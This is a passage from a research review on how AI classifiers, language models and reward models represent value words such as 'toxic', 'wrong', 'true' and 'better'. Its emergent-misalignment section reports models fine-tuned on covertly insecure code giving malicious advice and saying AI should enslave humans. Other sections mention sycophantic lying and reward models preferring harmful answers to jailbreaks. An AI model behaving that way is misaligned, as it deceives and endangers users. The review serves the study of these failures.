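*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises the deeper objection that training encourages a network to discard whatever is irrelevant to its labels, so its internal numbers are an unlikely place to find unlabelled differences. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the discarding is often incomplete, but a developer can't count on that. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that most methods for protecting small groups still assume that someone knows, or can approximate, what the groups are. Hill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They found that retraining a network's last layer helped because the new examples were better balanced between groups, and that it helped little or not at all without that balance.

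GEORGE is also poorly suited to finding the senses of a value word. Its premise is that a hidden subclass matters because the classifier does badly on it. The linear learner merges two senses of "good" but labels every contented and accomplished life correctly, so there is no accuracy gap between them for GEORGE to reduce.

### Toxicity

Most of this evidence comes from image labels such as "truck", which don't involve values. The value-laden label researchers have studied most in this context is "toxic", which moderators use for online comments. It seems to cover several clusters. *Opir* (2026), which describes a set of safety classifiers, divides toxicity into six subcategories and 41 finer labels, including personal insults, threats of violence, descriptions of gore, spam and gaslighting. Spam and gore seem to have little in common except that moderators want to remove both.

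A hate speech classifier may also learn to rely on simple features, such as offensive words. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) distinguishes explicit hate speech, such as slurs, from implicit hate speech, which works through stereotypes or sarcasm. It adds that members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur, and that people quote hateful language to oppose it. A classifier that relied on offensive words would miss the implicit cases and flag the reclaimed slurs. *DriftGuard* (2026) cites evidence of hidden stratification in text: classifiers of abusive language over-predict toxicity in some dialects and in comments that mention particular identities, and average scores can hide these failures.

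Hill and colleagues ran two of the tests described above on toxicity labels, using BERT and a large collection of online comments. They found no strong sign of neural collapse, and performance on the worst group depended closely on how evenly the examples were spread across the groups. But they grouped comments by whether each one mentioned a demographic identity, such as a race or religion, and such a mention is a misleading clue to toxicity rather than a different way of being toxic.

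The other findings are less directly about values. The work on small disjuncts applied rule-learning programs to tables of data. Shah and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Sohoni and colleagues used images or artificial data. D'Amour and colleagues studied text, and gender stereotypes are a moral concern, but their training labels were about sentence similarity and what pronouns refer to. None of these researchers trained a classifier on a single value label and then checked whether the label's senses could still be distinguished inside the network. A taxonomy like *Opir*'s would make such a test fairly easy. One could train a classifier on "toxic" alone, cluster its internal activations, and see whether threats, gore and spam form separate clusters.

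Even a good clustering result would separate only senses that apply to different cases. Two raters may call the same comment toxic, one because it is insulting and the other because it spreads a stereotype, and clustering the comments would not reveal that their reasons differ. The COMPAS dispute is an even clearer example, because its two criteria for a fair program can both be true of exactly the same programs when the groups have equal base rates. The labelled cases then form one cluster with two senses, and no method that looks only at the cases can tell the senses apart.

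## How do language models represent values, and does training on one value change the others?

A language model learns value words by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, where "unfair" and "cruel" turn up in arguments, novels and court reports. People in those texts often give their reasons, so the texts contain information about a word's senses that a label alone would leave out. Some researchers have looked for this information by measuring a model's internal activity while it processes moral sentences. Others train a model on one value and check whether its behaviour on other values changes.

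### Probes and directions

For each sentence, a language model computes a list of numbers at every layer, often between 2,000 and 8,000 of them. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on these lists to test what information the lists contain. Most probes are linear, like the formula *x* + *y* − 2 for good lives. A linear probe's weights define a *direction* in the space of possible lists, and lists further along that direction get a higher score.

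*Cosine similarity* measures how closely two directions agree. For two lists of weights *u* and *v*,

cosine = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

where *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of matching weights and |*u*| is the length of *u*. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine close to 0, so even 0.2 is worth explaining.

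Suppose that contentment and achievement were the only two internal numbers:

- contentment (1,0) and achievement (0,1): cosine = 0
- contentment (1,0) and "good" (1,1): cosine = 1/√2 = 0.71

The two senses of a good life have unrelated directions here, but a single direction for "good" also fits every label in our table. So finding a single direction for a word is weak evidence that it has only one sense.

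A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers *steer* the model by adding a direction to its internal activity while it runs, then check whether its answers change.

### Six moral foundations

According to Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped develop, human moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. If so, "wrong" covers at least six clusters of cases, such as cruelty, cheating and oppression.

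Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each foundation. The data consisted of 40 pairs of sentences per foundation, 32 for training and 8 for testing. Each pair had one moral sentence and one neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. The models were three small open ones from the research institute Ai2, with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The probes classified nearly all the test sentences correctly, which says little with so few of them. The study's main question was how the six directions relate to one another, and it distinguished three possible outcomes:

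| Outcome | Average cosine | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | near 1 | one direction for "moral", with no distinction between foundations |
| Isolation | near 0 | six unrelated directions |
| Integration | in between | six distinct directions with something in common |

The average cosine between foundations was 0.26 in the middle layers of the smallest model, and every pair had a positive cosine. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, and their average cosine was 0.013. The foundations therefore have something in common that the method doesn't produce by itself.

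When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted the non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, the average cosine similarity between their probes rose to 0.53, because all six probes partly learned to detect that set. Pairing each sentence with its own neutral version removes this effect.

The six directions also span five "effective dimensions", meaning that five independent directions are needed to account for at least 90% of the variation among them. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the calculation first subtracts the average of the six, which leaves at most five dimensions, and six random directions would also give five. As Reblitz-Richardson points out, the result only rules out collapse.

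It is also unclear whether the foundations have something moral in common or only emotional charge, since betrayal and cruelty are upsetting as well as wrong. One of the six non-moral probes was for sentiment, but the study did not include a set of probes for different kinds of emotional, non-moral content, which Reblitz-Richardson names as the missing control. If the common part is emotional charge, the six kinds of wrong might share little more than a tendency to upset people.

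The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, should form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind groups together, another. The directions did not group this way. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because there are only ten ways to split six values into two groups of three, too few for the test to reach conventional significance. Care paired most consistently with sanctity, at 10 of 16 layers, perhaps because both are about protecting something vulnerable.

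Reblitz-Richardson clustered the moral sentences by the model's internal activity, without using the foundation labels, and compared the clusters with the foundations. The best score was 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. In image classifiers, clustering could often recover hidden subclasses that shared a label. Here, someone who had only the label "wrong" would probably have missed all six of its senses by clustering, although probes trained with the foundation labels could detect each one.

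The common part appeared early in training. The average cosine was 0.06 at the start, rose to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, and then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. The model seems to have learned a general moral direction first and then gradually separated the foundations, much as image networks learn to tell animals from artifacts before they learn dog breeds.

### Dilemmas and new sentences

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. The probes distinguished dilemmas from matched neutral sentences with 94% average accuracy, though again on very few test cases.

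Two foundation directions define a plane, and part of a dilemma's direction lies in that plane. That part was about 12% for the dilemma's own two foundations, which contributed almost equally, and about 4% for pairs of unrelated foundations. So a model's representation of the nurse's dilemma seems to contain a little of both care and authority.

Reblitz-Richardson interprets the other 88% as representing the conflict itself, and concludes that the model represents moral tension rather than a judgment about what to do. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The dilemmas were short narratives, while the foundation sentences were plain statements, and the study's further analysis suggests that this difference in style explains much of the gap. Some of the rest may be noise, because each dilemma probe had only 16 training pairs.

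The foundation directions also depend heavily on the sentences used to find them. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis on the largest model with 30 short scenarios that psychologists had written and tested for other purposes. The directions again had a common part. But the care directions from the new scenarios and the original sentences had a cosine of only 0.19, and the two authority directions had a cosine of 0.07. Within the original set, *different* foundations had an average cosine of about 0.4 by the same method. This comparison is a little unfair, because the method used one shared set of neutral sentences, which inflates cosines within a set, and only five new scenarios per foundation. Still, it is premature to speak of a single care direction in these models.

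### Larger models and real posts

Yu, Yi and colleagues (*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, 2026) studied 14 models from four families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of five moral foundations, leaving out liberty. To get a direction for care, they took the average internal activity for the care scenarios and subtracted the average for scenarios that merely broke a social convention. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

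All five directions separated the relevant posts from the others in every model that had only been through pretraining. The separation on real posts was modest, although Yu and colleagues describe the foundations as highly separable. In the best of these models, the AUC averaged 0.66 across the foundations (0.5 is chance), even at the layers that separated the posts best. The directions were learned from tidy one-sentence scenarios and apply only loosely to the way people argue online.

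The relations between the foundations again differed from those the theory predicts. Loyalty and authority nearly merged in all 14 models. Sanctity was separate from the other foundations in 12 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. Loyalty and authority also had the highest cosine of any pair at the layer Reblitz-Richardson reports in detail, but sanctity paired with care in that study.

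A single moral foundation can itself be a family of narrower concepts. Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many narrower features, only a few of them active at a time. In one model, care divided into features for physical suffering and features for emotional distress. The number of senses of "wrong" that researchers find in a model therefore depends on how finely they look. Both studies also started from a list that psychologists had drawn up, and a probe can learn almost any category that someone labels consistently.

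The steering results are stronger, and they show that the foundations' directions affect what the models say. Adding a foundation's direction to a model's activity raised the model's agreement with questionnaire items about that foundation, and subtracting it lowered agreement. The effect was nearly proportional to the amount added in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation. Steering also shifted the models' answers about their political views, in line with the known link between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity.

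### Several ways to be true

"True" is a useful comparison because we can often check whether a statement is true without asking anyone how they use the word. Researchers have disagreed about whether language models have one general direction for truth or a separate one for each subject. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have both.

The researchers collected true and false statements of five types: true by definition, empirical, logical, fictional (such as facts about *The Lord of the Rings*) and ethical. They added two kinds of lying. In *sycophantic* lying, a model answers a science question, then switches to a different answer after hearing that a user with a PhD prefers it. In *expectation-inverted* lying, the user has asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so they count a true statement as a lie because it violates the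 user's expectations.

In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on any one of the five types of truth worked well on the other four. On the two kinds of lying, these probes had an AUC of about 0.55, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying did far worse than chance on ordinary statements, with an AUC of about 0.28. But a probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them.

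The model may have a common direction for truth even though the transfers failed. Our table of lives shows how this can happen. A probe trained to tell contented lives, at (4,0), from lives with neither good, at (0,0), can learn the direction (1,0). It then gives accomplished lives, at (0,4), the same score as lives with neither, so its AUC on them is exactly 0.5. A probe that learns (0,1) from accomplished lives fails on contented lives in the same way. The direction (1,1) separates both kinds of good life from the rest perfectly, but neither narrow training set steers a probe toward it.

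The same example shows that the successful probe is weak evidence of a single concept. The direction (1,1) is the sum of two unrelated directions, and a probe trained on all the data can find such a sum whether or not the model treats it as one concept. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility. They steered a smaller Llama model with their directions and measured how much more probable the model made right answers to factual questions than wrong ones. Most of the domain-specific directions slightly improved this measure, while the general direction slightly worsened it. The test favoured the specific directions, because it used only factual questions and the general direction also reflected sycophancy. Even so, a direction that is useful for detecting falsehoods may not be one the model uses to produce true answers.

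To find directions of different breadth, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on every type of statement, removed its direction from the model's activity, trained another on what was left, and repeated this several times. Each of the first five directions worked across all the types. After removing these and others that several types shared, they could still train probes that worked on a single type and were close to chance on the rest. When they separately erased the information about one type of truth, the remaining probes carried over to some types but not others. Their best account of these results gives most weight to directions shared by three to six types. This resembles Wittgenstein's thread of overlapping fibres, except that a few directions may be common to all the types.

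Ordinary cosine similarity predicted poorly which probes would transfer. It can mislead because a model's activity varies a lot along some dimensions and hardly at all along others. For example, the directions (1,3) and (1,−3) have a cosine of −0.8, but if the activity varies only along the first dimension, the two probes rank all cases identically. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted each dimension by how much the test data vary along it. The weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. The cosines between moral foundations are ordinary ones, so they may also not reliably predict how well a probe for one foundation would work on another.

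Later training can make a model's representations of different senses of a concept less similar. Companies turn a pretrained model into a chat assistant by training it further on examples and ratings of good answers. In the large Llama model, probes trained on the non-ethical types of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 before this stage and 0.62 after it.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the truth direction also depends on the layer and the prompt in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In early layers of one model, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" classified such sentences almost perfectly but misclassified nearly every negated sentence, apparently because it had learned something about the wording. This problem disappeared in later layers. When the prompt asked whether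 a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, the direction for simple facts was almost perpendicular to the original.

Probes trained on easy statements can also fail on harder ones. A probe trained to check how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was present in the model's representations. Probes for one-step arithmetic likewise failed on sums with two or three steps. The harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not rule out that length explained part of the failure.

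These results are a reason to be careful when interpreting directions for values. "Paris is in France" and "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" are presumably true in the same sense, but the model needs different computations to check them, and its directions for truth differ between the two. Similarly, if the directions for unfair pay and unfair trials differed, the difference might reflect how a model recognizes each case rather than two senses of "unfair".

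### Training on one value and testing the others

Training is a more direct test of how values are connected. If two values are unrelated in a model, training on one should not change the other. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested this with 66 values from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote to describe how its model Claude should behave. The values include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding padding, and respecting a user's choice after voicing concerns.

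The researchers found enough training examples for 49 of these values. They used direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of answers and makes the one that better fits the value more likely, and supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate answers that fit the value. They applied both methods to four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, training a fresh copy for each value. They then tested every copy on all 66 values, using about 11,000 scenarios in which two values support different actions.

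The *generalization score* measures how far training a model on one value moves it towards or away from another. Let *a* be how closely the model follows the second value before training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *a*′ be how closely it follows that value after training on the first.

- If *a*′ is at least *a*: score = (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*)
- If *a*′ is less than *a*: score = (*a*′ − *a*) / *a*

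Suppose a model acts honestly in 60% of the relevant scenarios. If training it to be concise raises this to 80%, the score is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, because the training closed half of the gap to 100%. If the training instead lowers it to 30%, the score is −0.3/0.6 = −0.5, because the model now acts honestly half as often.

Training on one value changed the others. In one typical set of results, for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, the average score on the trained value was 0.33. Other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18, more than half that score. In the worst case, training on one value removed 79% of the model's adherence to another.

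Liu and colleagues next tried to predict these effects before training. They calculated how similar each pair of values was, then checked whether more similar pairs had higher generalization scores. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted the scores, with a rank correlation of 0.05. They also compared values using the model's internal activity, representing each value as the average activity for answers that support it minus the average for answers that oppose it. This predicted the scores much better, with the best methods reaching a correlation of 0.45.

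A person comparing the descriptions might beat 0.05, which came from a standard program that converts sentences into numbers. Still, the result suggests that the sentence defining a value is a poor summary of what a model learns from examples of it. No similarity measure could reach 1, because similarity is the same in both directions, whereas training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty. Liu and colleagues put the ceiling at 0.89, so a score of 0.45 still leaves much of the variation unexplained.

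They also trained 64 copies of one model on different sets of six values, then inserted an answer that violated those values into each copy's conversation. Copies whose six values had more similar internal directions were more likely to return to them afterwards, with a correlation of 0.43. Models may therefore be less likely to keep a set of values that are only loosely related.

### Agreement between models, and four clusters

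The similarities between values followed much the same pattern across models, with an average correlation of 0.84, and patterns of generalization were also similar, with an average of 0.76. Liu and colleagues consider this initial evidence that models share a space of values, though whether agreement between models reflects a real pattern is a separate question.

The correlations behind the 0.76 average were higher within a training method than across methods. Patterns of generalization correlated at 0.87 to 0.94 when two models were trained by the same method, but at 0.58 to 0.69 when the methods differed, even for two copies of the same model. The two methods used different examples of each value, so part of what looks like a connection between two values may be a connection between the examples used to teach them.

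Liu and colleagues also sorted values into clusters. For this they used a larger list of 266 values that researchers had identified in real conversations with Claude, and a model they had not trained in the earlier experiments. They settled on four clusters:

| Cluster | What its values are about |
|---|---|
| Attunement | healthy relationships and users' emotional growth |
| Rigor | careful reasoning, objectivity and doing tasks well |
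| Stewardship | the long-term welfare of society and of third parties |
| Integrity | professional norms, intellectual honesty and seeking the truth |

These clusters predicted which values would generalize alike better than two existing classifications did, one based on descriptions and the other on theories of human values. When the researchers repeated the procedure with another model, the two sets of clusters matched only moderately, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is identical. The underlying similarities had a correlation of 0.82. Largely the same values resembled each other in both models, but the boundaries between clusters differed, as one would expect if values are related by family resemblance.

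### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security holes without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. It did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code in those examples was just as insecure, so the effect seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

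*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident and explained it only vaguely, as a "malicious persona" that the model had learned from the code. Later researchers produced it with other training data and methods. Anna Soligo and colleagues asked why a model would learn to behave badly in general when the examples require only one bad habit. They found that a model can learn the habit alone if training also penalizes changes to its behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, it learns the general behaviour, which fits the examples with a smaller change to the model and holds up better under small disturbances. Image classifiers similarly tend to learn simple rules. If a model already has something like a direction for bad behaviour, moving along it is easier than learning to behave badly only when writing code.

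Other findings make the effect look less like the discovery of a single core of badness:

- Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in 8 models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds they displayed.
- A paper called *Position* (2026), which asks for stronger evidence in this field, reports on training with unusual aesthetic preferences and with scatological ones, neither of them malicious. About 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers that followed counted as misaligned, which is close to the rates that some earlier studies found after training on malicious examples.
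- *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was sensitive to superficial features of the training data. A few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely due to differences in the length of the answers. The paper also found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment.

The results on harmless preferences are the hardest to reconcile with the idea of a core. If training on odd tastes produces about as many bad answers as training on malicious examples, some of the spread may come from disturbing a model's usual behaviour in any direction. That can't be the whole explanation, because it would make the exception for security classes hard to explain.

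### A common core of good and bad

The senses of "bad" probably share some common core in a language model. If they were as separate as the two meanings of "bank", training the model on insecure code should not affect its advice about anything else. But the core could reflect which traits appear together in text rather than an understanding of what makes things bad. In fiction and journalism, people who secretly sabotage their clients' work also tend to lie and threaten, so a model has to learn that these traits go together to predict text well. The model would then have a cluster much like Boyd's, but the mechanism that keeps its properties together would be the way people write about villains, which may be a poor guide to wrongs that respectable people commit.

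Emergent misalignment is also hard to compare with the findings of Liu and colleagues because the tests measure different things. A model that gives malicious advice is failing on many values at once. In Liu and colleagues' scenarios, two values always conflict, so a gain for one tends to be a loss for the other, and a model could hardly improve on all 66 together. In our example, the first kind of test measures movement along (1,1), from lives with neither good towards lives with more of both, while the second measures movement along (1,−1), from achievement towards contentment. These directions are at right angles, so a model could have a strong common direction for good against bad, and we could not infer from it how the model trades one good against another.

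Some evidence suggests that training models on some good traits can change others. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Jagadeesh and colleagues in which training on specific positive traits made models behave better across many tests. They also cite Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that models trained to be warmer and more empathetic became more sycophantic and made substantially more errors.

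## What does a reward model learn when raters use one word in different senses?

Developers usually teach a language model what a good answer is by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. A *reward model* learns from many such comparisons to score answers, and the developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. But raters can mean different things by "better". One may choose the more helpful answer and another the safer one, and the same rater may do both on different days. The data typically record only which answer won, and the reward model must combine these results into a single score for each answer.

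### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer *a* a score *r*(*a*) and assumes that

*P*(*a* beats *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer 1 point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one 2 points ahead wins 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing.

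The formula allows for raters who make mistakes, but it assumes that all raters judge by the same scores, so odds must multiply. If p beats q at odds of 3 to 1 and q beats r at 2 to 1, p must beat r at 6 to 1. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out exactly when a set of preferences has this form. Building the comparisons artificially can guarantee it, if each winner is drawn from a source of good answers and each loser, independently, from a source of bad ones. If the preferences don't have this form, training still produces scores, and the probabilities they predict are as close as possible to the real ones on average, with the most weight on the pairs that raters compared most often.

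### Average win rates

Suppose 55% of comparisons follow the ranking p, q, r, from best answer to worst, and the other 45% follow q, r, p. Perhaps some raters are judging helpfulness and others safety, and p is a helpful but risky answer. Nobody records which criterion each rater used.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this *hidden context*, meaning something that affects the comparisons but isn't part of the reward model's input. They proved that ordinary preference learning then ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that amounts to ordering answers by their average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give any answer any score.

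In the example, p beats each of the other answers 55% of the time. Answer q beats p 45% of the time and always beats r, while r beats p 45% of the time and never beats q. The average win rates are:

- p: (0.55 + 0.55)/2 = 0.55
- q: (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725
- r: (0.45 + 0)/2 = 0.225

The reward model therefore gives q the highest score, although most comparisons rank p first. This happens because training stops when no change to any score would improve the fit, and at that point the model's predicted number of wins for each answer equals the actual number. An answer with more wins must have a higher score. Solving for the scores in this example gives 1.52 for q, 0.99 for p and 0 for r, which lead to these predictions:

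| Comparison | Actual share of wins | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| p beats q | 55% | 37% |
| p beats r | 55% | 73% |
| q beats r | 100% | 82% |

The total for each answer is right, but the prediction for every pair is wrong.

The choice between p and q also depends on r, which no rater ranks first. If the data contained only p and q, p would win. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes the same problem in direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. In one of its examples, raising a third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two. More data of the same kind would not fix the problem, because it isn't a sampling error.

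Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 55% falsely ranked q last, the average win rates would be 0.55 for p, 0.50 for r and 0.45 for q, so their favourite, p, would win.

### Compromise or mediocrity

Choosing q may be sensible, because if p is dangerous and q is almost as helpful, most people would want the model to give q. But the comparisons don't show whether q is almost as helpful as p or far less helpful.

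We can see the difference by adding a fourth life to our table, with contentment and achievement both at 0.1. Suppose raters judge half of the comparisons by contentment alone and half by achievement alone, and ties count as half a win.

| Life | Win rate, judged by contentment | Win rate, judged by achievement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0) | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| (0,4) | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
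| (0.1,0.1) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| (0,0) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The reward model ranks the life at (0.1,0.1) first, although that life is hardly good in either sense. Replacing it with a life at (3,3), which many people would consider an excellent compromise, would produce the same table, because the new life would also come second in each sense and win rates here depend only on the order.

Raters who choose inconsistently in close calls would supply some of the missing information, because their inconsistency shows how much a difference matters to them. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula within each sense, with contentment or achievement as the score, they choose almost at random between lives that score 0.1 and 0. The average win rate of the life at (0.1, 0.1) then falls to 0.36, well below the contented life's 0.66. If a life at (3, 3) took its place, that life's average win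 rate would be 0.72, against 0.54 for the contented life.

Siththaranjan and colleagues compare ranking answers by Borda count with ranking them by their average value across hidden contexts. The two rankings are the same if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. They can differ when an answer matters much more in one context than in another. In one example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes. These users slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which greatly harms the few users who need them. Borda count gives little weight to how much those users need the grants, because it effectively replaces each value with its percentile. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that this can also be an advantage, since serving whoever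 has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Even a better algorithm cannot always recover the average value across senses from comparisons. Suppose a word has two equally common senses. One answer is worth 0 in both, and another is worth 3 in one and −1 in the other, for an average of 1. If we change the second answer's values to 1 and −3, its average becomes −1, but it still wins half of the comparisons.

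*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example with three political groups. Borda count gives first place to an option that each group ranks only second or third. The average reward instead favours an option that one group ranks first and another ranks second. In another example, training favours medium-length summaries, which no type of user strongly prefers.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one dataset

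Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on a public dataset from Anthropic. For half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. In the original data, a model could infer the criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour. To hide the criterion, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the other criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original raters, it agreed with them 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had.

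They then trained three reward models and tested them on 187 pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful answer.

| Training labels | Scores the harmful answer higher | Picks the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
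| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is nearly as good as the first at judging helpfulness, but it scores the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. An answer that explains how to cut down a stop sign is more helpful than a refusal, and when one score covers both helpfulness and harm, helpfulness can outweigh harm. The experiment shows what mixing two senses does, but not how often raters mix them, because the criteria were known in advance and the relabelling was artificial.

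### A distribution of scores

The remedy Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to learn a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the model gives answer *a* a mean *μ*ₐ and a standard deviation *σ*ₐ and assumes that

*P*(*a* beats *b*) = Φ((*μ*ₐ − *μ*_b) / √(*σ*ₐ² + *σ*_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large *σ* means that an answer's score depends heavily on something the model can't see. In the other version, the model assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. This version can fit the example of p, q and r perfectly. It can always give q a score of 3 and r a score of 2, and give p a score of 4 with probability 0.55 and 1 with probability 0.45. The model has then learned that p is divisive, which a single score can't express.

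The average of the distribution is less informative. In this fit, p averages 2.65 and ranks below q. If its higher score were 10 instead of 4, p would average 5.95 and rank above q, but every comparison would come out the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a related result for normally distributed scores. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same number leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so comparisons can't be used to determine the absolute size of the disagreement. The paper's solution is to also collect labels on whether single answers exceed each of two fixed thresholds. The proportions above the two thresholds determine the mean and standard deviation.

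A developer can use the distributions to detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from spread within each answer's distribution. With the version that uses normal distributions, the share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture.

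A developer can also be cautious and rank each answer by a score near the bottom of its range. With the ten-score version, this reduced the share of jailbreaks on which the model preferred the harmful answer from 32.1% to 13.4%, without affecting its accuracy on helpfulness. With the normal version, the share fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, and accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. Caution works here because one of the two senses is about avoiding harm. In our table of lives, it would lower the ranking of both kinds of good life, since each scores zero in one sense.

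The distributions also don't show which answers score well under the same sense of the word. The model treats the scores of two answers as independent draws, so it can learn that both answers divide raters, but not whether the same raters like both.

### A hidden variable for each rater

If each rater labels several pairs, a model can use some of the labels to predict the others. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represent each rater by a short list of numbers, *z*. One network, the encoder, reads a few of the rater's comparisons and outputs a distribution over *z*. The reward model then scores an answer from both its text and *z*. Training maximizes

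average log *P*(the rater's choices, given *z*) − *β* × *D*

where *D* measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard normal one. This penalty discourages the encoder from storing details about a rater that don't help to predict choices.

Poddar and colleagues tested the method with simulated raters, each of whom judged answers by one criterion, such as helpfulness or honesty. The researchers left out pairs of answers on which all the raters agreed. The reward models were built on GPT-2, a small language model. The table shows how often each type of reward model predicted a rater's choice.

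| Raters | Single score | Distribution | Rater variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two criteria | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| Four criteria | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The distributional model does no better than the single score because it doesn't know whose choice it is predicting.

However, *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) later found that the encoder can stop distinguishing between raters. With four criteria, this happened at every value of *β* tested, on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The smaller model predicted 57.0% of choices, compared with 57.1% for a single score. Kim and Kim think the reward model learns to ignore *z* because it can already predict many choices from the text of the answers, and the penalty then removes whatever information *z* still contained.

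Even an informative-looking *z* may not help. In one run with two criteria, 88% of its numbers varied appreciably across the test data, but accuracy was 62.37%, compared with 62.25% for a single score. (That baseline is far above the 49.8% Poddar and colleagues reported, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.)

To solve this, Kim and Kim pair each rater with an invented opposite who makes every choice the other way, and train the encoder to give the two raters opposite values of *z*. This kept *z* informative in all their tests. Accuracy rose to 61.6% with four criteria but only to 63.3% with two, so most of the disagreement between these raters may still be unexplained.

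### Several reward models

Raters may instead fall into a few groups. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model to each group without knowing who belongs to it:

1. Start with one reward model per group.
2. Assign each rater to the model that makes that rater's choices most probable.
3. Retrain each model on the comparisons of the raters assigned to it.
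4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.

This is a mixture model, like the ones psychologists use for categories, but it clusters raters rather than cases. In a test with 60 simulated raters of two types, the model had put every rater in the right group after four rounds. The researchers had set the number of groups to two, and the types differed more clearly than real people often do.

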